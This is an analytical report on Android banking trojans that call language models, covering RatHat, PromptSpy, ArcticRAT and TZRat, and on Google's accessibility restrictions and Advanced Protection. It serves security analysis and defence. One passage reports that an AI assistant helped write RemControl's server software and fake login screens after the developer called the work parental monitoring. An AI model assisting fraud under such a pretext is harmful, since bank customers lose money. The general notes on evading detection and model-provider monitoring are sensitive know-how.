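Zimperium emphasised RatHat's use of AI. According to Poireault (2026), in *New ‘RatHat’ Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data*, the company reported that the malware sends the live accessibility tree to a popular AI assistant. Zimperium did not name the assistant, but one of its diagrams suggests Gemini. Arntz (2026), in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*, summarises the finding more strongly, saying that a "live AI assistant" determines where to tap or scroll and that RatHat does not follow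 a hardcoded script.

Cleafy, which sells fraud protection to banks, published its own investigation, *From BlackCat to Panda Workshop*, twelve days after Zimperium's. The malware it describes, RatHat, does have fixed automation and queries Gemini when that automation fails, for example because the phone runs an unfamiliar manufacturer-customised version of Android or is set to an unexpected language.

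The requests that Poireault lists fit Cleafy's description. RatHat uses the model to find the position of a named button, to read the button's exact text, or to find out whether it should scroll. In each case, RatHat's own code specifies what to look for. If RatHat needed the "Send" button on a German phone, the model could return the label "Senden" and the coordinates (940, 1560), but the instruction to send would come from RatHat's code. PromptSpy relied more on Gemini, which chose each action towards a goal.

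The two companies therefore describe much the same kind of help but give different impressions of how much RatHat depends on it. If a live assistant guides all its movements, RatHat could do almost nothing without one, but if Cleafy is right, it would still work on the phones its developers had prepared for. Cleafy's account is more convincing on this point because it specifies when the malware calls the model.

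How much the model adds would then depend on how often the fixed automation fails. If the automation works on 90% of victims' phones, Gemini can increase the number of phones RatHat controls by at most a ninth, but if it works on only half, Gemini could up to double the number. Researchers could measure the difference by running RatHat on many kinds of phone in a laboratory, with and without access to the model.

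Arntz also argues that a variable path makes RatHat harder for security tools to detect if they look for known files or behaviour. This too matters less if the path varies only on unfamiliar phones. The operators can also avoid detection in a more conventional way, by setting their control panel to rebuild the malware on a schedule so that its files no longer match known samples.

Cleafy has counted nearly 100 deployments of that control panel since April 2026, in campaigns targeting Europe, Latin America and South-East Asia. A deployment is a criminal's installation of the panel, which may control many infected phones or none. Cleafy infers that the developers rent out RatHat and that each customer runs a separate copy of the panel. The malware on the phone changed little between late 2025 and September 2026, while the panel went through three generations in six months, so most of the developers'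 visible work went into running the business.

The Russian security company F6 published a third investigation on 24 November. Antipov (2026) reports in *Google Gemini помог хакерам создать универсальный банковский троян* ("Google Gemini helped hackers create a universal banking trojan") that F6 found about ten infected phones in Russia and Belarus in October. F6 identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and inexpensive. F6 thinks the model saves the developers work in adapting RatHat to different languages and versions of Android, which agrees with Cleafy's account.

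F6 also believes that RatHat could attack customers of any financial institution in the world. Only ten phones in two countries are known to be infected, but F6 warns that they may be the start of a larger campaign, because criminals sometimes wait a long time between infecting a phone and stealing money.

### AI in other parts of the crime

Criminals also seem to have used models to develop malware. RemControl, a banking trojan that Group-IB described in September 2026, had targeted customers of more than 30 banks in six countries since July. Coker (2026), in *RemControl Banking Trojan Gives Attackers Remote Control of Android Devices*, reports that the trojan's developer seems to have used an AI assistant to build much of the server software and the fake login screens. The malware on the phone is a conventional trojan that uses an accessibility service and sends the operator a map of the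 buttons and text on the screen, much like the information that RatHat sends to Gemini.

Group-IB believes the developer told the assistant that the software was for parental monitoring. The resulting documentation calls the theft of login details "quiz completion". As in the OS-Blind tests, the assistant's cooperation probably depended on how the developer described the job.

ArcticRAT, which Zimperium reported in November, uses a language model after it has stolen a victim's text messages. Zimperium's *Threat Intelligence* says the malware uses xAI's Grok to search the messages for one-time codes and account balances. RatHat's control panel also uses a model to estimate each victim's bank balance from text messages and give the phone a score.

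Finding a six-digit code in a message hardly requires a language model. Account balances are harder to find, because every bank words its messages differently and victims may speak many languages. The balances help criminals decide whom to rob first. When an operator has to carry out each theft by hand, as with the Anatsa trojan, this information may be more useful than help with finding buttons.

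### TZRat's phrasebook

TZRat, which ESET reported on 1 December 2026, deals with unfamiliar phones differently. ESET's *Silent takeover* (2026) describes a built-in phrasebook in 38 languages that it uses to navigate the settings. Zorz (2026) reports in *TZRat Android malware turns on developer mode to spy on screens* that the trojan can also handle 12 versions of the Android interface.

When TZRat reaches a screen it cannot handle, it sends the screen's details to the operators' server and acts on the reply. ESET suspects an AI model writes these replies but has no evidence of this. A person could be writing them, or the server could be looking them up in a list of known screens.

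TZRat is disguised as the Chrome browser. It records what victims type and streams their screens to its operators without Android's usual request for consent. ESET found it on devices in Romania and the United Arab Emirates. It has more than 100 commands and no proven use of AI, which shows how much developers can do with labels and layouts collected in advance. They have to update that collection as Android changes, and a model could save them that work.

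The six cases compare as follows:

| Malware | What AI did | Did AI help choose taps on the phone? |
|---|---|---|
| Android.Phantom | Found advertisements in screenshots | Yes, inside a hidden browser |
| PromptSpy | Kept the malware in the list of recent apps | Yes, for that one function |
| RatHat | Found buttons and estimated bank balances | Yes, when fixed automation failed, according to Cleafy |
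| RemControl | Helped write server software and fake login screens | None reported |
| ArcticRAT | Searched stolen messages for codes and balances | None reported |
| TZRat | Possibly interpreted unfamiliar screens | Suspected but unproven |

### Could automated transfers become cheap again?

Automated transfer systems were expensive because each banking app needed its own script. Cleafy warns that a model could remove the need for these scripts by reading the interface and returning the next action. Cleafy calls the return of these systems "a scenario worth preparing for rather than a speculative one".

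Earlier research supports the technical part of this warning. In the payment routines and other banking attacks that Xu and colleagues analysed, most of the calls inspected the screen and few acted on it. Models are good at recognising screens. In phone tests by Sun and colleagues, an open model completed nearly all the misuse tasks, although the tests did not focus on bank transfers.

RatHat has some of the parts needed for transfers guided by a language model. F6 found that it can carry out preset actions when a particular screen opens, and can replace the payment details that a victim enters. F6 thinks criminals could use the preset actions to send money as soon as a customer logs in to a banking app. But somebody has to script those actions in advance. Cleafy presents model-guided transfers as a future danger, not as something RatHat already does.

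The RatOn trojan still used automated transfers in 2025. According to Zimperium's *Rapid Response* (2025), it targeted Czech and Slovak users. This narrow targeting is consistent with Cleafy's view that the cost of scripts holds criminals back. A model would matter most for attacks on the many smaller banks that have not been worth writing a script for.

Using a model also has drawbacks for a thief. The commercial models that Sun and colleagues tested took several minutes per task, long enough for the owner to pick up the phone, although malware can hide its activity behind a fake update screen. A model may also press the wrong button where a tested script would not. The thief loses nothing directly from such a mistake, but it may alert the bank or the victim. The bank can still delay a large payment to a new recipient even if the malware fills in the form correctly.

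All of this happens after the victim has installed the malware and turned on its accessibility service. Arntz points out that most of RatHat's tricks depend on persuading someone to do both. PromptSpy, RemControl and TZRat also needed accessibility access, and the reports on them do not attribute this access to AI.

A made-up example shows how the two barriers interact. Suppose 10,000 people visit a fake download page, 100 install the app and 50 of those turn on its accessibility service. If the criminals have scripts for the banks of 20 of these victims, they can attempt 20 automatic transfers. A model that could operate the apps of 45 victims would raise that number to 45. But if better warnings or restrictions reduced the 50 victims to five, the criminals could attempt at most five transfers, even with a perfect model.

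Cheaper transfers might also lead criminals to try to reach more people. If each infected phone brings in twice as much money, they can spend more on advertisements and text messages to infect others. The need to persuade victims has limited banking trojans since Cerberus but never stopped them. Cleafy's warning is therefore a reasonable forecast of what happens on phones that are already infected, but a weaker forecast of total losses, which also depend on whether Android and its users keep the malware out and whether banks stop the payments.

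### What the model providers did

Google's known response to PromptSpy and TZRat concerned the apps, not their use of Gemini. ESET shared its findings on both with Google through the App Defense Alliance, in which security companies help Google find harmful apps. Neither trojan had ever been in the Play Store, and Play Protect blocks the known versions of both.

Play Protect has to recognise new versions as they appear, but RatHat is rebuilt on a schedule to evade tools that recognise known files. According to Coker, RemControl's installer also interferes with Play Protect's network connection before installing the trojan.

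ESET does not mention any action against PromptSpy's access to Gemini. As of early December 2026, neither Google nor xAI appears to have said publicly what it did about the access that RatHat and ArcticRAT used. Either company may have closed accounts without announcing it. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how long the access lasted or whether the provider noticed the abuse before security researchers did.

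A provider can stop malware from using its model by cancelling the API key, a code that identifies the customer making the request. RatHat's key is in its configuration, so researchers who find it can report it. Cancelling a key may help only temporarily, since PromptSpy, for instance, received its key from the operators' server and did not have to carry one permanently.

Cancelling the key also disables only the functions that depend on the model. PromptSpy would become easier to close, but its operators could still control the phone. If Cleafy is right, RatHat would fail on more unfamiliar phones but keep working on others. ArcticRAT's operators would still have the stolen messages but would need another way to sort them.

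Providers would have trouble identifying such customers from individual requests. RatHat uses the model for actions that Poireault describes as non-malicious, and a testing tool or an aid for blind users might also use a model to locate a button. Monitoring the whole account might reveal that one key is in use on phones in several countries, mostly to navigate settings. Even then, the provider might have to ask the customer what the software is for.

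There may be no model provider that can act against some of this malware. Android.Phantom ran its image-recognition model on the phone. If a model answers TZRat's requests, it is behind the operators' server, so researchers who study an infected phone cannot see which model it is. The AI assistant's role in RemControl was over before the malware reached its first victim.

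## Android's restrictions on accessibility services, up to December 2026

PromptSpy, RatHat, RemControl and TZRat all needed an accessibility service to operate a phone, whether or not they used a language model. Google sets Android's conditions for that access, so it can hinder all such malware at once. It first tried to do so in 2017 and has added restrictions several times since, mostly by distinguishing apps made for disabled people from other apps.

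### The attempt of 2017

In 2017 Google emailed developers whose apps used an accessibility service for purposes other than helping users with disabilities. Wccftech's *Google To Discard Apps That Use Accessibility Services* reports that they had 30 days to explain this use, remove the feature or withdraw the app, and that they could lose their developer accounts for serious or repeated violations. Android Central's *Apps using Accessibility Services improperly could be removed from the Play Store* mentions the password manager LastPass and the automation app Tasker among the apps that relied on these services.

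Developers objected, and in December Google paused the deadline while it evaluated "responsible and innovative uses" of the services (Android Police, 2017). heise online's *Android 17*, published in March 2026, says Google seems never to have enforced the threat. When Google later returned to the subject, it could recommend alternatives for many features that had relied on accessibility services, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*.

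### Who counts as an accessibility tool

Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* sets out the Play Store's current rules for accessibility services. Since 3 November 2021, developers of apps built for Android 12 have had to declare any accessibility service and get Google Play's approval.

A developer can claim that an app is an "accessibility tool" by setting an attribute in the file that describes the service to Android. Google Play then reviews the claim. The developer has to describe a core feature that needs the service, say which disabilities and users it is for, and provide a video of the service in use. The app's primary purpose must be to help disabled people, and this should be obvious from its store description. Screen readers, Braille systems, and programs for operating a phone by voice or with switches qualify, and tools for people with cognitive impairments can too.

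Google does not count antivirus software, automation tools, assistants, monitoring apps, cleaners, password managers or launchers (apps that replace the home screen) as accessibility tools. A general voice assistant does not qualify even if it sometimes helps people with motor impairments, because the category depends on whom the developer made the app for, not who uses it. Judging apps by their purpose makes sense because Huang and colleagues found that the access an app requests does not distinguish malware from assistive software.

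Apps that are not classed as accessibility tools can still use an accessibility service on an ordinary phone, but they have to explain inside the app what they will read and why, and the user has to agree. Accessibility tools are exempt from this requirement.

These rules cover only the Play Store, where PromptSpy and TZRat never appeared. The review also relies partly on what developers report. Developers must submit a new declaration if they change how their app uses the service, but a criminal who plans to add malware in an update is unlikely to submit one.

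### Agents that plan their own actions

In October 2025 Google announced stricter wording for its policy on accessibility services, which took effect on 28 January 2026. According to Google's *Preview* of the policy, developers cannot request the accessibility interface for an app that "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions". Google described this as a clarification of existing rules. It argued that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

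Apps may still run automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, such as a user's rule to press "Send" at six every evening. They may not have a language model decide that pressing "Send" is the next step towards a goal. Most GUI agents choose their actions this way, so they cannot use an accessibility service if they come from the Play Store.

Verified accessibility tools are exempt if the autonomous function serves their core purpose of helping disabled people. A developer could therefore offer an agent that orders groceries for people who cannot use a touchscreen. The agent would still have to follow Google's policies on malware, deception and user data.

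Google's objections apply more to malware than to an agent acting at its user's request. But a reviewer can read a fixed script and would have trouble predicting what a model will do. Google also tells developers to use narrower interfaces where they can, and AppFunctions is meant to be such an interface for agents.

The policy affects independent developers most. Preinstalled assistants, such as Google's Gemini and Doubao's phone assistant, have other ways to operate apps. The policy also doesn't cover agents that work through the Android Debug Bridge.

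### Apps from outside the store

Android began restricting permissions for sideloaded apps in version 13. Bayton's *Android 13 & up restricts permissions when apps are sideloaded* lists accessibility, notification access and drawing over other apps among the permissions that may be affected. *Cloak and Dagger* had combined accessibility with drawing over other apps, and the Alien trojan used notification access to read every notification. If a user tries to grant a restricted permission, Android blocks the attempt and, in newer versions, warns that the permission could put personal and financial information at risk.

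The user can override the refusal in the phone's settings. Google advises against this unless the user trusts the developer, but acknowledges that some legitimate apps need it, including apps for disabled people. Without this override, nobody could use a screen reader installed from outside the store.

The override also adds a step that a criminal has to persuade the victim to take. This probably protects some people, but Kaspersky predicted in *Restricted Settings in Android 13 and 14* that the restrictions would stop only old malware, because criminals would adapt. Several trojans of 2026 support this prediction, since they came from outside the Play Store and still obtained accessibility access.

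Google has since made it harder to distribute apps anonymously. According to its policy timeline, developer verification starts on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, where a verified developer must register an app before people can install it in the usual way. Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* reports that students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 20 devices without government identification. People can still install other unregistered apps through the Android Debug Bridge or through a longer process with checks designed to resist coercion. Verification lets Google identify who is responsible for an app, but it doesn't establish whether the app needs an accessibility service.

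### Hiding sensitive parts of the screen

App developers can also protect particular parts of their own apps. Manuel and Clifford (2025), in *Enhancing Android security*, promoted a flag called accessibilityDataSensitive, which marks something on the screen, such as a bank balance, as sensitive. Screen readers and other services that are declared as accessibility tools can still read it and interact with it, but other accessibility services cannot.

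Google recommends the flag for login pages, payments and anything that displays personal or financial data. Apps that already used an older setting against deceptive overlays get the new protection automatically. An engineer at the financial company Revolut welcomed the change because the company could gradually retire the defence it had needed to build against accessibility malware.

Google presented the flag as part of Android 16, although Guardsquare's *Attack techniques overview* lists it for Android 14 and later. The flag helps only if developers use it, and most of the authenticator apps Xu and colleagues tested did not hide their codes.

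The flag also relies on developers to declare honestly whether their services are accessibility tools. Google says the Play Store will reject an app falsely declared as an accessibility tool and that Play Protect will block it on users' phones. The defence against malware from outside the store therefore depends on Play Protect, which Cerberus switched off and RemControl tried to disrupt.

Legitimate apps also lose access. According to heise online, password managers such as Bitwarden use the accessibility interface to find the fields in a form. They need it most on login pages, which is also where Google most wants developers to use the flag.

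### Protection during phone calls

In 2025 Google began protecting people from scammers who guide them by phone. The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) reports that, during calls, Android stops users from granting accessibility permissions, sideloading apps or disabling Play Protect. Sharma's *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (2026) says the accessibility restriction applies to calls with unknown contacts.

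This measure places little burden on disabled people, because few need to turn on a new accessibility service during a call with a stranger. Someone might need to if their phone company or support worker is helping them set up a screen reader, but they can add the helper to their contacts or finish the setup after the call.

In December 2026 Google also blocked access to developer options during such calls, including the setting that turns on the Android Debug Bridge. TZRat, which turned on developer mode, could do so by operating the settings itself, so a rule about what the user may do during a call would not necessarily affect it. The call protections also do not cover people who install malware after seeing an advertisement or a text message, as RatHat's victims did.

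### Android 17's Advanced Protection

Advanced Protection is an optional mode, introduced with Android 16, that turns on many security features with one switch. Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) reported in February that Google was testing a rule for the mode that restricts accessibility services. On 1 October, Lee (2026) announced the rule for Android 17 in *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe*. When the mode is on, only verified apps in the accessibility tool category can use an accessibility service.

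Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* describes a test in March with dynamicSpot, an app that displays notifications in floating pop-ups. The reporters could give the app accessibility access on a phone with Android 16, but not on Android 17 with Advanced Protection Mode on. Android 17 also withdraws the permission from apps that already have it, so the rule can disable malware already on the phone.

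The mode is much harder to get around than the earlier restrictions because its parts reinforce one another. According to Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android*, it blocks the installation of apps from unknown sources and keeps Play Protect on. Users cannot exempt a single app, but they can turn off the whole mode with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and heise online found that the notice about a blocked app offers a way to do this. A scammer may still persuade someone to turn the mode off, but malware cannot press the buttons unless it already has another way to control the phone.

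The main weakness of Advanced Protection is that people have to turn it on. Lee describes it as a defence for at-risk and security-conscious people, and mentions attacks on elected officials, journalists and public figures. Banking trojans mostly target ordinary bank customers, and someone who would install a fake Chrome update from a text message is probably less likely than average to have looked for a special security mode. In the earlier made-up example, 50 people turned on a trojan's accessibility service. If one phone owner in 20 used Advanced Protection and these victims were typical, it would have protected two or three of them.

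Google could protect many more people by applying the accessibility rule to every phone, but users of automation apps and older password managers would lose features. Google dropped a milder version of this idea in 2017.

### The changes of December 2026

Until December 2026, Advanced Protection was close to all-or-nothing, as *Google may soon loosen one of Android's strongest security features* (Sharma and AssembleDebug, 2026) described it. On 1 December, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) announced two ways to make it more flexible.

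Some protections became "expert features", which users can turn on individually. These are intrusion logging, USB protection and a setting that stops the phone from automatically reconnecting to Wi-Fi. *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection* (Keverenge, 2026) also lists private DNS, which encrypts the phone's requests for website addresses. The accessibility rule is not an expert feature, so it remains part of the standard package.

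Users can also pause Advanced Protection for three hours, after which it turns back on automatically. Keverenge explains that people previously had to turn the mode off to install an app from outside the Play Store, and might then forget to turn it on again. Google has not specified how the pause affects the accessibility rule. Because the pause disables the whole mode, it presumably lets other apps use accessibility services until the mode returns, when Android should withdraw their access.

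A three-hour pause is safer for someone who would otherwise leave the mode off for weeks, but it adds a risk for someone who would never have turned it off. An automated transfer takes minutes, and the bank may not be able to recover the money once the protection is back. The restrictions during phone calls would still apply if a scammer stayed on the line.

The same update lets organisations turn on Advanced Protection for the phones they manage. This excludes the expert features for now, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android's strictest security mode gets a three-hour timeout*. It may do more to spread the accessibility rule than the pause does, because staff would get the protection without having to look for it.

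### Who loses access

The restrictions affect apps differently depending on where they come from and what they are for:

| App | Advanced Protection off | Advanced Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reader from the Play Store | Can use an accessibility service | Can still use it |
| Password manager or rule-based automation app from the Play Store | Can use a service if the user agrees | Loses access |
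| General AI agent that plans its own actions | Store policy prohibits it from using a service | Android blocks it too |
| Assistive app from an unknown source | Can use a service if the user overrides the restriction | Users cannot install or update it |
| Banking trojan from an unknown source | Can use a service if the victim overrides the restriction and Play Protect misses it | Users cannot install it |

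Bitdefender, which makes security software, says its Web Protection, Chat Protection and App Anomaly Detection features stop working when Advanced Protection is on. It tells customers that they currently have to choose between these features and Advanced Protection, and says it is looking for a solution. Advanced Protection includes Google's own checks for dangerous websites and scam messages, so customers who choose it keep some comparable protection.

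An exception for individual apps would solve Bitdefender's problem, but scammers could then ask users to grant one, and a trojan posing as a security app could plausibly claim to need it. Google's refusal to allow exceptions is probably right for people at high risk. Android Authority similarly called the loss of convenience a fair trade for those who need such strong protection.

The trade-off is harder for disabled people who rely on apps outside Google's category. Someone with a tremor might use an automation app to turn a long series of taps into one, or a general voice assistant instead of a specialised tool, but the category excludes both. A journalist with a tremor may have to choose between the phone's strongest protection and using the phone comfortably. The mode also blocks updates to assistive apps from unknown sources, even for people who installed them earlier and depend on them.

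Google says the rule blocks a method of attack "while preserving vital assistive technology". That is true of screen readers and other recognised tools. Disability organisations do not appear to have taken a public position on the rule, and nobody seems to have measured how many disabled people use the excluded apps. Google could reduce the harm to disabled users without admitting more malware by individually reviewing the automation apps that many of them use, even those made for the general public.

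### Apple's systems

The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026) compares Advanced Protection with Apple's Lockdown Mode, which is also optional and disables some functions for security. Apple's ordinary settings differ more from Android's. On a Mac, a program needs the user's permission in the privacy settings to control other programs, and a separate permission to record the screen. Apple does not limit the first permission to software for disabled people, so users can also grant it to automation tools and GUI agents.

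On the iPhone, Apple provides the screen reader, voice control and switch control itself, and does not let ordinary apps read or operate other apps' screens. A trojan therefore cannot ask its victim for the permission that Cerberus relied on. But a blind person who finds Apple's screen reader unsuitable cannot install another, whereas on Android they could, even with Advanced Protection turned on.
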